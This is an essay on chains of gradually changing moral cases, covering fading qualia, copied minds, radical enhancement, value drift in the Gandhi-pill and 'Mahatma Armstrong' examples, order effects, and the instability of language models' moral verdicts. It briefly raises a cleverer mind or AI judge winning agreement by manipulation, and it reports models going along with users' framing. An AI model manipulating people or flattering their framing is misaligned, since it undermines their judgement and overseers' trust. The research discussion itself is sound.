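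Some real patients are blind but insist they can see, so people can evidently be very wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe is impaired too, since his ability to observe his own experience has failed completely. Chalmers can deny this only by defining impairment in terms of functional organization, which assumes much of what he set out to show.

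Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites, although it resembles the paradox of the heap of sand. He allows that experience might fade by degrees, then argues that the faded cases are implausible in their own right. He never claims that one neuron can't make a difference.

The main objection is that the middle cases may be borderline cases of an experience rather than cases where it has faded. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) considers the possibility that an experience is simply a certain pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is unclear whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but the statue never becomes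 a bronze of someone else.

Joe would be like the half-gold statue. There would be no clear answer to whether he has Chalmers's vivid experience, but he clearly wouldn't have a fainter one. He would therefore not be a conscious person who is wrong about what he sees. On many theories of vagueness, there would also be no particular neuron whose loss definitely ended his experience. Chalmers's two possibilities would then not be the only ones.

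This reply requires consciousness to have borderline cases. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find that hard to believe, because it seems that Joe must either have some experience or have none. Mogensen points out that consciousness presumably evolved by small steps too, and that a sharp first moment of consciousness also seems incredible in evolution.

The other drawback depends on the order in which the surgeon replaces the neurons. If replacing all the neurons that handle vision first left Joe blind but otherwise normal, he would be badly wrong about his own experience, and Chalmers's argument would apply again. Mogensen therefore has to say that experience belongs to the whole pattern, so that Joe keeps all of it, loses all of it, or is a borderline case for all of it. This seems the harder drawback to accept. A builder could at least find out whether judges accept it, by writing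 one version of C3 in which the chips are scattered through the brain and another in which they have replaced whole regions.

Mogensen aims only to rebut the argument, so the principle could still be true. But if he is right, there may be no correct yes or no answer to whether there is experience in C3, and judges who are unsure may not be missing anything.

Judges also cannot settle the matter by questioning the being at C3. Its chips reproduce the old pattern exactly, so it will give the same answers it would have given at C0. Chalmers describes a related thought experiment in which a switch sends signals through either a piece of living brain or its silicon duplicate. He sees no point in performing it, because he already knows he would report no change. A verdict on C3 therefore depends heavily on the judge's theory of what experience requires. It would help to ask each judge separately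 whether the being has experiences, and to accept "there may be no answer" as a reply.

Chalmers extends his argument to later links by varying what replaces the neurons. He imagines tiny people taking over from the neurons one by one, then fewer and fewer people sharing the work until one does all of it from written records. If that series preserves experience, so should a move from separate chips to a single program. This matters at C6, where a builder could easily make that move without noticing, although the table avoids it by keeping the hardware the same.

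### How unsettled the target is

Experts lean towards thinking that a computer could have experiences. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds, defined as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience, are possible in principle. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind most likely to have experiences. These results give C6 some support, but many participants came from groups that study digital minds, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find the idea plausible or important.

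A participant who shared the median view would still have to allow at least a one in ten chance that the being at C6 experiences nothing. The survey also doesn't settle the moral question, because it mostly asked for forecasts, and someone can be sure that a copied mind has experiences without being sure that ending it is as bad as killing a person. Participants disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall. They also expected the public to disagree about whether such minds exist and to underestimate how much these minds can suffer or flourish. Their 90% estimate therefore can't replace the missing verdict on C9.

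### From one mind to two

Ending the first machine may seem less serious at C7 than at C6, even though nothing about that machine has changed, because her memories and plans will carry on in the second machine. It may also be unclear whether the first machine has a separate mind to end.

In *Quantity of experience*, Nick Bostrom (2006), a philosopher then at Oxford, argues that a copied brain has its own stream of experience. He uses *Duplication* for the view that two brains in the same conscious state have two streams of experience, and *Unification* for the view that they share one. He leaves open how many persons there would be. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so nobody can object to the copying on the grounds that it does. Bostrom finds this hard to believe.

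The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely. Every possible state of a human brain would then occur somewhere, whatever anybody did, so Unification would imply that nobody can cause pain. Unification also implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1990) defended Unification with a chain of his own. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same signals. A researcher swaps a quarter of one for the matching quarter of the other, and continues until all the matter has changed places. You never seem to move across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that two streams explain the case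 just as well. Each lump of brain has its own stream at every moment, and it makes no difference whether we say the brains moved or exchanged their parts.

If there is one stream at C6 and two at C7, the second must begin somewhere between them. To find where, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines splitting one lengthwise. He describes the process for a single copper wire.

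1. Signals pass along the wire.
2. Somebody imagines a plane running down the middle of it. No current crosses the plane.
3. A thin sheet of insulation goes in where the plane was.
4. A cut through the insulation separates the two halves, and they move far apart.

Splitting every wire, memory cell and logic gate in the same way produces two computers. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and moving the halves apart only separates things that already work independently, so the second stream must begin when the insulation is added. Before then, if the upper half of a wire were blocked, current would flow around the blockage through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond only to its own inputs.

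A builder could therefore fill the gap between C6 and C7 with cases of incomplete insulation, and Bostrom shows two ways to do this. One is to insulate a few components completely, then a few more. Once the separate part is large enough to support experience by itself, a fragment of her experience exists twice, and that fragment grows as more components are insulated. The other way is to put very thin insulation everywhere and gradually thicken it, so that signals cross less and less often. Every part of her experience is then affected equally at each stage, and Bostrom finds it implausible that a slight thickening would suddenly double it all. He concludes that there can be a fractional amount of experience, such as one and a half streams. Half a stream of pain would feel exactly like a whole one, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than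 when two do. The two routes start and finish with the same machines but would give judges entirely different cases in between.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) support Bostrom's idea of fractional minds, absurd as it sounds. *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* argues that most theories ground consciousness in processes that can overlap or be partly present, so minds need not come in whole numbers. It adds that the number might have no definite value. Others use the same case to argue against the idea that computers can be conscious. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Percy and Gomez-Emilsson call this the "slicing problem". If it seems incredible that a sheet of insulation could create a second mind, that is some reason to doubt that the computer was conscious to begin with.

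The problem could also affect C6 by accident. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) describes a computer that performs every computation twice for reliability. If duplicate programs count separately, that computer seems to contain two observers. On Bostrom's account, the answer would depend on how long the two computations run before they rejoin. A builder who wants exactly one mind at C6 should specify hardware without this redundancy.

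Someone can also grant Bostrom the two streams and reply on moral grounds. *Replication Ethics* (2017) describes the view that running the same mind again creates a distinct life but adds no value, because the same experiences have already happened. Someone who holds this view can accept Duplication and still think it hardly matters if one of the machines at C7 stops. The view has some appeal for happy lives but much less for painful ones, since it implies that torturing a second copy in exactly the same way does no further harm. Bostrom's point about an infinite universe also applies to this view, because if every experience already happens somewhere, no life would add any value.

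Bostrom's arguments are therefore good support for the claim that ending one copy at C7 ends a stream of experience, but they don't establish that this is as bad as killing an ordinary adult. Killing usually also destroys memories, plans and relationships, and at C7 all of those survive in the other machine. Judges who say no at C7 may think that destroying these things is a large part of what makes killing wrong.

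The last two cases test that explanation. In C8, the copy that is ended has lived one minute that the other has not. Doctors routinely give patients sedatives that make them forget the minutes before an operation, and nobody calls that killing, so a judge who cares mainly about lost memories will see little difference from C7. In C9, a year of friendships, work and changes of mind would be lost. The same judge might then answer yes again, and the verdict curve would dip at C7 and rise again. A builder who asked only about C6 and C9 would miss the dip.

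A year is also about half a million times as long as a minute. If the verdicts on C8 and C9 differ widely, the obvious cases to add are copies whose lives have differed for an hour, a day, a week and a month.

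## Chains in which the judge changes too: from medicine to deep enhancement

In the chain about a copied mind, the being changes from case to case while the people judging it stay the same. In a chain about enhancement, the judge can change too. A woman who improves her mind in stages decides on each new stage with a mind already changed by the earlier ones, and towards the end she may be the only person who understands the decision.

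The invented chain below starts with ordinary medicine. In each case, a rescuer can save either a woman or an unenhanced stranger, but not both, and judges say whether he should prefer the woman.

| Case | What changes | What she is like afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Doctors restore her memory after a head injury | As she was before the accident |
| E1 | They raise her memory to the top of the human range | She learns a long poem in one reading |
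| E2 | They raise it beyond any human's | She remembers every word she reads or hears |
| E3 | They give her new senses and link her brain to other people's | She feels magnetic fields and shares thoughts without speaking |
| E4 | She abandons her former projects | Her old work, friendships and plans no longer interest her |
| E5 | Further changes take her mind out of human reach | No human can follow her reasoning |

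The anchor is the common verdict that gifted people have no stronger claim to rescue than anyone else. That verdict applies to E0 and E1, since a few people already have the memory she has at E1.

In every case the two people are the same age, have the same number of years left and would do equal good for others. Without that last condition, judges might save her at E2 because she could cure diseases, as they might save a surgeon in an epidemic, and we would learn nothing about her own claim. E3 also needs splitting, because it adds senses and shared thought at the same time. If other people hold some of her thoughts, judges may feel that part of her would survive anyway.

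### What a flat verdict curve could mean

Suppose nearly every judge says no in all six cases. One explanation is that they are right, because enhancement can't raise anyone's *moral status*, the standing that gives a being its basic protections, such as the right not to be killed.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends this view in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats personhood as a threshold. Any being that can be accountable for reasons has passed it, and all who have passed it have the same status, however far past it they are. Similarly, an expert on politics gets one vote like everybody else. On Buchanan's view, the woman at E5 might be more admirable than the stranger but would have no higher status.

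This explains the anchor very well, but it doesn't explain why there should be only one threshold. The philosopher David DeGrazia argues that anyone who draws a line between persons and animals that merely feel should accept a second line, between persons and beings far superior to them.

Humans with very limited cognitive capacities also raise a problem for this account of status. Jeff McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* examines common beliefs about animals, fetuses and humans born with cognitive capacities no higher than those of some animals. Most people think these humans have the same status as everyone else, but if status depends on being accountable for reasons, some of them lack it. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs another basis for equality, and it is then an open question whether the woman at E5 still has that basis.

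The other explanation of the flat curve is that the judges have missed a real change, because a being could have higher status than a person. The argument is that if people have higher status than dogs because their minds can do more, a being whose mind is as far above ours as ours is above a dog's might have higher status than we do. Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks nobody can rule such beings out, though he grants the evidence for them isn't conclusive. McMahan thinks the prospect of enhancement makes the old puzzles about status harder but also helps with the question of what makes people inviolable.

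Higher status could mean greater inviolability. Many people think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but might accept killing one to save a million. It could be wrong to kill a being with higher status even to save a million people.

The weak point is that nobody can name the capacity that would give the woman extra status. Being accountable for reasons is at least a candidate for the capacity that separates people from dogs. A defender can fairly reply that a dog couldn't have named that capacity either, but this leaves no way to tell whether the woman gains the extra status at E3, at E5 or never.

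The analogy also assumes that people have higher status than dogs. Douglas (2012), in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, discusses a model that DeGrazia tentatively defends, on which all sentient beings have the same status but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests. On this model, a rescuer should normally save a human before a dog even though their status is equal. If this is right, a curve that rose at E3 might show only that judges think she has more to lose. It would help to ask a second question, such as whether a surgeon may kill the stranger for an organ that would save her. Someone who thinks only that she has more to lose can prefer her in a rescue and still forbid the killing.

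*Weak transhumanism*, which classifies kinds of enhancement, cites an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could even lower a person's moral status. It also proposes that an enhancement is probably radical if it starts a serious debate about moral status, whichever side wins, though there are exceptions. For example, someone whom doctors enable to run at 100 miles an hour is radically enhanced, but nobody would think her moral status had changed.

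A flat curve is therefore weak evidence for Buchanan's view. Every judge available today is unenhanced, and so benefits from the verdict that the woman has no stronger claim than an unenhanced stranger. The self-serving bias named in Douglas's title could produce the same flat curve as a sound grasp of human equality.

### Checking a link for status quo bias

Another possible distortion is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with a much less reliable one. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the reliable group, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper service. In the unreliable group, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8%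 preferred the more reliable service.

Bostrom and Ord propose the *reversal test* to detect status quo bias. A judge might think it would be bad overall to raise everyone's memory slightly. If he thinks lowering it slightly would also be bad, he is claiming that human memory is now at a *local optimum*, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few possible levels can be local optima, so he needs to explain why the present one is. If he can't, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

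The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, came close to this position on length of life. In 2003 it worried that much longer lives might be worse, but said it didn't want lives to be shorter either. Bostrom and Ord complain that it didn't pursue the subject further.

There are several ways to meet the challenge:

- Evolution may have found the best level already. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. It is less plausible for intelligence, since a bigger brain uses more energy and food is now easy to get.
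- Changing may cost more than it gains. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit.
- The change may be too risky. Bostrom and Ord answer that greater intelligence would also help people to deal with other dangers, such as pandemics.
- The change may not benefit the people who already exist, for instance if a very large enhancement replaced someone with a different person. They compare this with children, who change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks that is bad for them.

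Their *double reversal test* is meant to deal with all of these at once.

1. A poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. It seems clear that people should take the therapy.
2. Years later the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they ever were.
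3. Should they put poison back in the water to prevent this? That seems absurd.
4. But leaving the water alone has the same result as enhancing everyone in a world that never had the poison. If the result is good in one world, it should be good in the other.

The test is persuasive about consequences, which are all that Bostrom and Ord claim to assess. Someone who thinks people must not redesign themselves, whatever the results, can consistently oppose both poisoning the water and enhancing people.

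A builder can adapt the first test to rescue, although rescue is a different matter from good consequences. A judge who says that a better memory wouldn't strengthen the woman's claim should say whether a worse one would weaken it. He will probably say that a modest loss wouldn't, which is consistent. If he also thinks that a being with a dog's mind would have a much weaker claim, then he thinks claims grow stronger with mental capacity up to the human level and no stronger beyond it. Buchanan can explain that pattern, because people are accountable for reasons and dogs aren't. A judge who has no such explanation may just be ranking his own kind highest.

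Both tests work best on a single link in the chain. Bostrom and Ord concede that the first test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. An unbiased judge might welcome E2 and reject E5 if the best level lies between them.

They also repeat the poison story to make a chain. One poison after another enters the water, people take a therapy each time, and average intelligence ends up far above today's. They ask at which point anyone should have stopped. But in the first round, people of ordinary intelligence decide not to put the poison back. The people deciding in the second round are already cleverer, and those in the tenth are cleverer still. By then we no longer know that ordinary people would agree with them.

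### Agar's line between moderate and radical

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who has written several books on enhancement, accepts moderate enhancement, which goes up to or near the limits of what humans can now do. He rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those limits. In this chain, E1 is moderate, E2 is close to the boundary between the two, and E3 to E5 are radical.

*The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) distinguishes two ideals. On the objective ideal, a larger improvement in an ability is always worth more. On the anthropocentric ideal, which Agar defends, worth depends partly on a human standard, so a very large improvement can be worth less to a person than a smaller one. A woman with an excellent memory can still enjoy reminiscing with her friends. At E2 she would remember every word, and she might no longer share much of their enjoyment.

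This gives Agar an answer to the reversal test. He can argue that people have reason to value the kind of life they lead, and that small changes leave that life intact while large ones don't, without claiming that human abilities are at their best possible level. Ben Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, treats this as a form of evaluative conservatism, according to which people should have some preference for the values in their present way of living even if enhancement offers great goods.

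But beings at any level of ability could say the same. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe couldn't have foreseen literature or humour, and by Agar's reasoning it had grounds to refuse. A defender of Agar can accept this and add that we are glad nobody acted on those grounds.

At the far end of the chain, judges may not know enough to either welcome the change or refuse it. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* argues that radical enhancements are probably transformative, meaning nobody can know what they are like without undergoing them. It borrows Bostrom's example of a mind as far above ours as ours is above a beetle's. It also treats sharing a mind with others as impossible to comprehend in advance, so E3 is a harder case than it looks.

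*Weak transhumanism* suggests getting round Agar's line by reaching radical enhancement through a series of moderate ones. If each step takes a person only slightly beyond what is then normal for her, no step is radical, and she can reach E5 without ever crossing the line. But Agar defined moderate enhancement by what humans can do now, so anyone making this argument has to defend letting the standard move up with every step.

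### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* shows with simple numbers how the standard can change. Somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will turn him into a murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Somebody then offers him the same amount to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He accepts, because the money could save lives and, with 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone.

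On reflection, the original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and stop at 95%. But the Gandhi at 95%, who cares slightly less about pacifism, decides whether to take the sixth. Suppose each Gandhi will accept a successor up to five points below himself.

| Pills taken | Money received | Reluctance left | Would the Gandhi of five pills earlier accept this? | Would the original Gandhi? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
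| 5 | $5 million | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | $10 million | 90% | Yes | No |
| 50 | $50 million | 50% | Yes | No |
| 100 | $100 million | None | Yes | No |

Approval is not transitive here. The original Gandhi approves of the Gandhi at 95%, who approves of the Gandhi at 90%, but the original doesn't approve of the Gandhi at 90%. Twenty rounds of approval turn him from a pacifist into a murderer, even though no version of him regrets his own choice.

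One reader of the essay noticed that in these figures each pill removes one percentage point of the original reluctance. If each pill instead removed 1% of what was left, Gandhi would still have about 37% of his reluctance after 100 pills, since 0.99 to the 100th power is roughly 0.37. He would lose it more slowly, but the original Gandhi would still want to stop after five pills.

Alexander thinks refusing even the first pill is excessive, since taking it is nearly a free million dollars. He suggests that Gandhi instead set a limit, or fence. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The fence stands at a *Schelling point*, an arbitrary place that becomes important because people treat it as the dividing line. Gandhi has to set the fence before he starts, because after five pills, at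 95%, he would rather set it at 90%.

The top of the human range could serve as a fence of this kind. Even someone unconvinced by Agar's reasons for stopping there might want to choose a conspicuous stopping point in advance.

The pills are an extreme case because they act directly on the value Gandhi uses to judge them. A better memory doesn't have to do that. At E2 the woman may want everything she wanted at E1 and be better at getting it. By E4 her values have clearly changed, so her approval of each later step is much weaker evidence that her earlier self would have wanted it.

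### Whose approval counts

Two standards are obvious for a series like this. Under the first, the person about to take each step must approve it. Under the second, the person who started must approve each step, once she understands where it leads. All of Gandhi's pills pass the first standard, but only five pass the second.

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) applies the problem to the idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they were cleverer and more like the people they wish to be. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more altruistic, followed by versions who each extend that concern further, until the result looks absurd.

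His readers disagreed about where it went wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had proposed the idea about AI, imagined showing the series to an AI as an example of what to avoid, and the AI asking which step was the first forbidden one and what rule forbids it. One reader said the first step, and another said the last. A third joked that he wasn't clever enough to answer and would ask the AI to make him cleverer, and that it would then ask him for a rule about which upgrades are safe.

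The argument for asking the first person is that she is the one with something to lose. If she can veto any step, nobody can lead her gradually to an outcome she would hate. But one reader pointed out that a committed racist would then never accept a non-racist version of himself, even if he had changed only by learning more and reasoning better. Another compared the first person to children who learn that they will care more about work than play, and who treat growing up as a problem to solve.

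Approval by each predecessor allows that kind of growth. It also means that each decision is made by someone who can understand the next step, which the first person may not. Another reader argued that the first Armstrong should have no vote on the final values until he has gone through all the arguments, because his own values may have implications that he would find even stranger. That is a good reply if every step rests on an argument, but Gandhi's pills change his values without one, and he still approves of each pill.

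It therefore matters whether a later self disagrees with the first because she has learned something or only because she has been altered. One suggestion is to let the later self argue her case to the first, and to go on only if she succeeds. In the rescue chain, suppose the woman says at E1 that she has no stronger claim than a stranger, and at E5 that she does. Her later verdict deserves some weight if she can give reasons that persuade people at E1, but very little if she can only report that it now seems obvious, especially as she is one of the two people in danger.

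But a much cleverer mind could also win agreement by manipulation. A reader raised this worry about Armstrong's series. Forbidding deception doesn't fully address it, because somebody must still decide which facts the listener needs to hear. The same worry would arise with a succession of AI judges.

A compromise from the same discussion lets values move only two or three steps from the original, and further only if the person at that point agrees. This gives the racist some room to improve, though perhaps not enough. The rule is also less strict than it sounds, because the person who agrees to the extension has already changed. If Gandhi were limited to five pills, the Gandhi at 95% would happily allow himself five more.

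Armstrong proposed a different check, starting the process from many sets of values and seeing where each one ends. If ten trillion starting points led to only a thousand endings, he would conclude that the process was flawed, because it would be shaping the outcome more than the original values did. A reader objected that there might be far fewer good endings than starting points. Convergence alone can't show which explanation is right, since a pill that removed everyone's reluctance to murder would also lead very different people to the same ending.

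## Collecting verdicts without the order shaping them

Suppose a researcher shows a judge the chain about a copied mind one case at a time, from C0 to C9. At C0 the judge says that ending the woman's life would be as wrong as killing an ordinary adult. Each case looks much like the one before, and he gives the same answer through C5. If he gives it again at C6, he may have thought about that case, or he may just be repeating his earlier answer.

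His answers alone can't show which. In experiments with colours, invented categories and moral dilemmas, earlier cases changed people's answers to later ones. The colour experiments suggest the change can go in either direction.

### Switching late and switching early

Suppose a woman names each colour in turn along a row of squares that runs by small steps from clear blue to clear green. She might keep saying "blue" for longer than she would if she saw the squares separately, which is called *hysteresis*. Or she might switch early and say "green" at a square she would have called blue if she had seen it on its own, which is called *enhanced contrast*.

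In *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, the philosopher Diana Raffman (2017) describes an experiment she ran with the colour-vision psychologists Angela Brown and Del Lindsey. People's answers showed both patterns, even though only the order of the colours changed. Raffman suspects that vague words couldn't apply to continuously varying things, such as colours, without order effects of this kind. If that is also true of "wrong", telling judges to concentrate won't remove these effects.

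Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for hysteresis and found the reverse. Their participants classified squares on the border between green and blue or between yellow and orange, and they tended to switch early, both when they chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no to one name. This didn't happen when they had to match colours instead of naming them, which suggests that the order affected their choice of word more than how the squares looked to them. Egré and his colleagues explain the result by saying that a borderline square is both green and blue in a loose sense and neither in a strict sense, so people have some basis for using either word.

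In a moral chain, hysteresis would extend the anchor's verdict to too many cases, while enhanced contrast would extend it to too few. We can't assume that moral verdicts show the same mixture of the two effects as colour judgements. But because the effects work in opposite directions, a researcher can't correct the results by a standard amount and has to measure the effect of order in each chain.

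### How one classified case moves the boundary

The experiments in Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), *The Slippery Slope Argument*, show one way a case can influence the next. Sixty psychology students at Cardiff University read about an invented dispute over which parts of Finland deserved protection from building. Land qualified if it had an "unusually high number of large animal species", but nobody had set a threshold.

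All the students learned that places with 224 and 259 species had qualified, and that places with 114 and 149 had not. They also read about one more place, which had 194 species in half the students' version and 218 in the other half's. Thirty of the students learned that this place had qualified too, and then had to classify a new place with 179 species.

When the extra place had 194 species, 11 of 15 students said that the new one qualified. When the extra place had 218, none of 15 did. This makes sense because the new place's count, 179, is only 15 below 194 but is closer to 149, which failed, than to 218.

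The other thirty students rated a slippery slope argument, which opposes a proposal on the grounds that accepting it will lead people to accept something worse later. In this case, the argument was that protecting the extra place would lead to protecting the place with 179 species. The average rating was 4 when the extra place had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) again found that people think such arguments are stronger when similar items have been put in the same category. Two of the paper's experiments concern this effect. A third tested how probable the bad outcome seemed, and in a fourth, people who were more confident in their classifications also tended to find the argument stronger.

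Groups of 15 are small, but 11 against none is a very large difference. The students were still right to use the official decision about the place with 194 species, because it gave them information about where the officials drew the line.

A judge working through a moral chain has no one to tell him the right answer at C5, so he supplies his own, perhaps with little confidence. If he then treats that answer as a precedent for C6, he is using his own guess as evidence.

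### Philosophers and order

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three, even though moral philosophers spend their careers comparing cases.

Some of their cases were trolley problems, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it only by shoving a person into its path. People were more likely to judge the two acts morally equivalent if they had seen Push first. Order also affected verdicts on Switch more than verdicts on Push. This suggests a problem for chains, because verdicts are most likely to shift on the cases that follow one with a firm verdict.

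In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half first read instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

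The order effects were no smaller among philosophers, among people who had reflected, or among people who already knew the trolley problem, claimed a stable opinion or claimed expertise on the issue. Wording also affected the philosophers' answers to a question about a disease, which differed depending on whether the options described how many people would be saved or how many would die, although the numbers were equivalent. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later work has confirmed the original findings on order.

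Fifteen seconds is not much time to reflect, and a week might reduce the order effect. These experiments also used pairs of famous cases that differ greatly, so they don't show how big the effect would be over ten cases that differ slightly. They do rule out the easy solution of hiring experts and asking them to be careful.

### Unstable verdicts from language models

Language models are very useful here because a researcher can present each case in a new conversation, which contains none of the earlier cases. But a model's verdicts can also vary for other reasons, and a researcher who ignores this could mistake noise for a change along the chain.

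*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured this using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Another model rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways that kept the central conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten versions, blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declining to decide. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so results may differ for newer ones.

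| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the model saw the same text again | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or an irrelevant sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to persuade, such as "everyone says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain itself before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to the system message, where developers put standing orders | 22.5% |
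| No instructions: the model just responded to the dilemma | 55.0% |

Trivial edits therefore changed the verdicts no more than asking again did. Switching the point of view, for instance by calling the narrator "the main person" instead of "I", changed them far more.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude from the last three figures that the instructions matter most, but part of the gap probably comes from a harder sample. Those figures come from 100 original dilemmas, chosen so that each kind of blame was equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable.

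Rewriting the dilemmas changed the models' verdicts most often when no one was clearly at fault. It flipped 54.0% of the "no one" verdicts, compared with 8.9% of the verdicts that the other party was at fault. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's wish for a cup of caffeinated tea. Three of the four models gave the verdict that no one was at fault. When the rewritten story ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four gave the verdict that he was at fault.

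Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also checked whether uncertainty predicts such flips. They gave a model the same dilemma 15 times and calculated the *normalized entropy* of its answers:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. The entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the verdicts. With five possible verdicts, 12 answers of one kind and 3 of another give an entropy of about 0.31. The predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4. The paper's abstract gives a correlation between uncertainty and flips of 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model, but its results section gives 0.23 to 0.49, so the strength of the connection is unclear.

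Uncertain answers are an easy way to spot cases that need more testing, but steady answers can still depend on how the prompt is arranged. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on about 96% of the dilemmas, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts on the smaller sample when the instructions moved to the system message.

Some changes of verdict are reasonable because the facts have changed. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied such changes in 22 models. They altered 302 dilemmas by stressing the good consequences of breaking a moral rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning a stranger into a relative. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

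They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's verdicts shifted most when the victim was a relative (12.2 points) and least when consequences were stressed (8.3 points), whereas most models shifted most when consequences were stressed. How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to how closely its shifts matched theirs. One small model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, matched people's original verdicts on only 35% of the dilemmas, but its shifts were fairly close to theirs for two of the three kinds of change.

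Sauter and Schirmer's results give developers little reason to expect that an AI system that agrees with people on every anchor in a chain will also change its verdict where people would. However, 20 dilemmas are too few for a precise comparison.

Training a model to be more consistent may not improve its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, write competing arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, judge which arguments were better, and learn from its own judgements.

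After the training, the model's verdict flipped in 6.6% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two options in ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But it accepted the framing of a user's question in 7.5% of advice posts, up from 5.2%, and picked the right moral for 53.4% of a set of fables, down from 56.5%. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3%). Two variants of the training also made the model's verdicts steadier without making it less likely to go along with users. The researchers trained each version only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

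In that experiment, "order" means the order of two answers to one question, and none of these three studies gave a model a graded chain of cases. The warning still applies to such chains, because a developer could train a model to give the same verdicts regardless of the order of the cases, and those verdicts might be no better than before.

### A procedure for collecting the verdicts

The safest design measures the verdicts separately and then measures the effect of order on purpose.

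1. *Judge each case alone.* For a model, every case gets a new conversation. People can't forget on request, so each person should judge only one case from the chain. The same person can also judge one case from each of several unrelated chains, much as each participant in Sauter and Schirmer's survey saw only one version of any dilemma.
2. *Randomise what is left.* Chance should decide which person gets which case and whether "yes" or "no" comes first among the answers.
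3. *Ask many times.* Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers per dilemma from each model, using three forms of the question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions. Sixty answers from one model are more like one person answering sixty times than like sixty people, so it is worth using several models.
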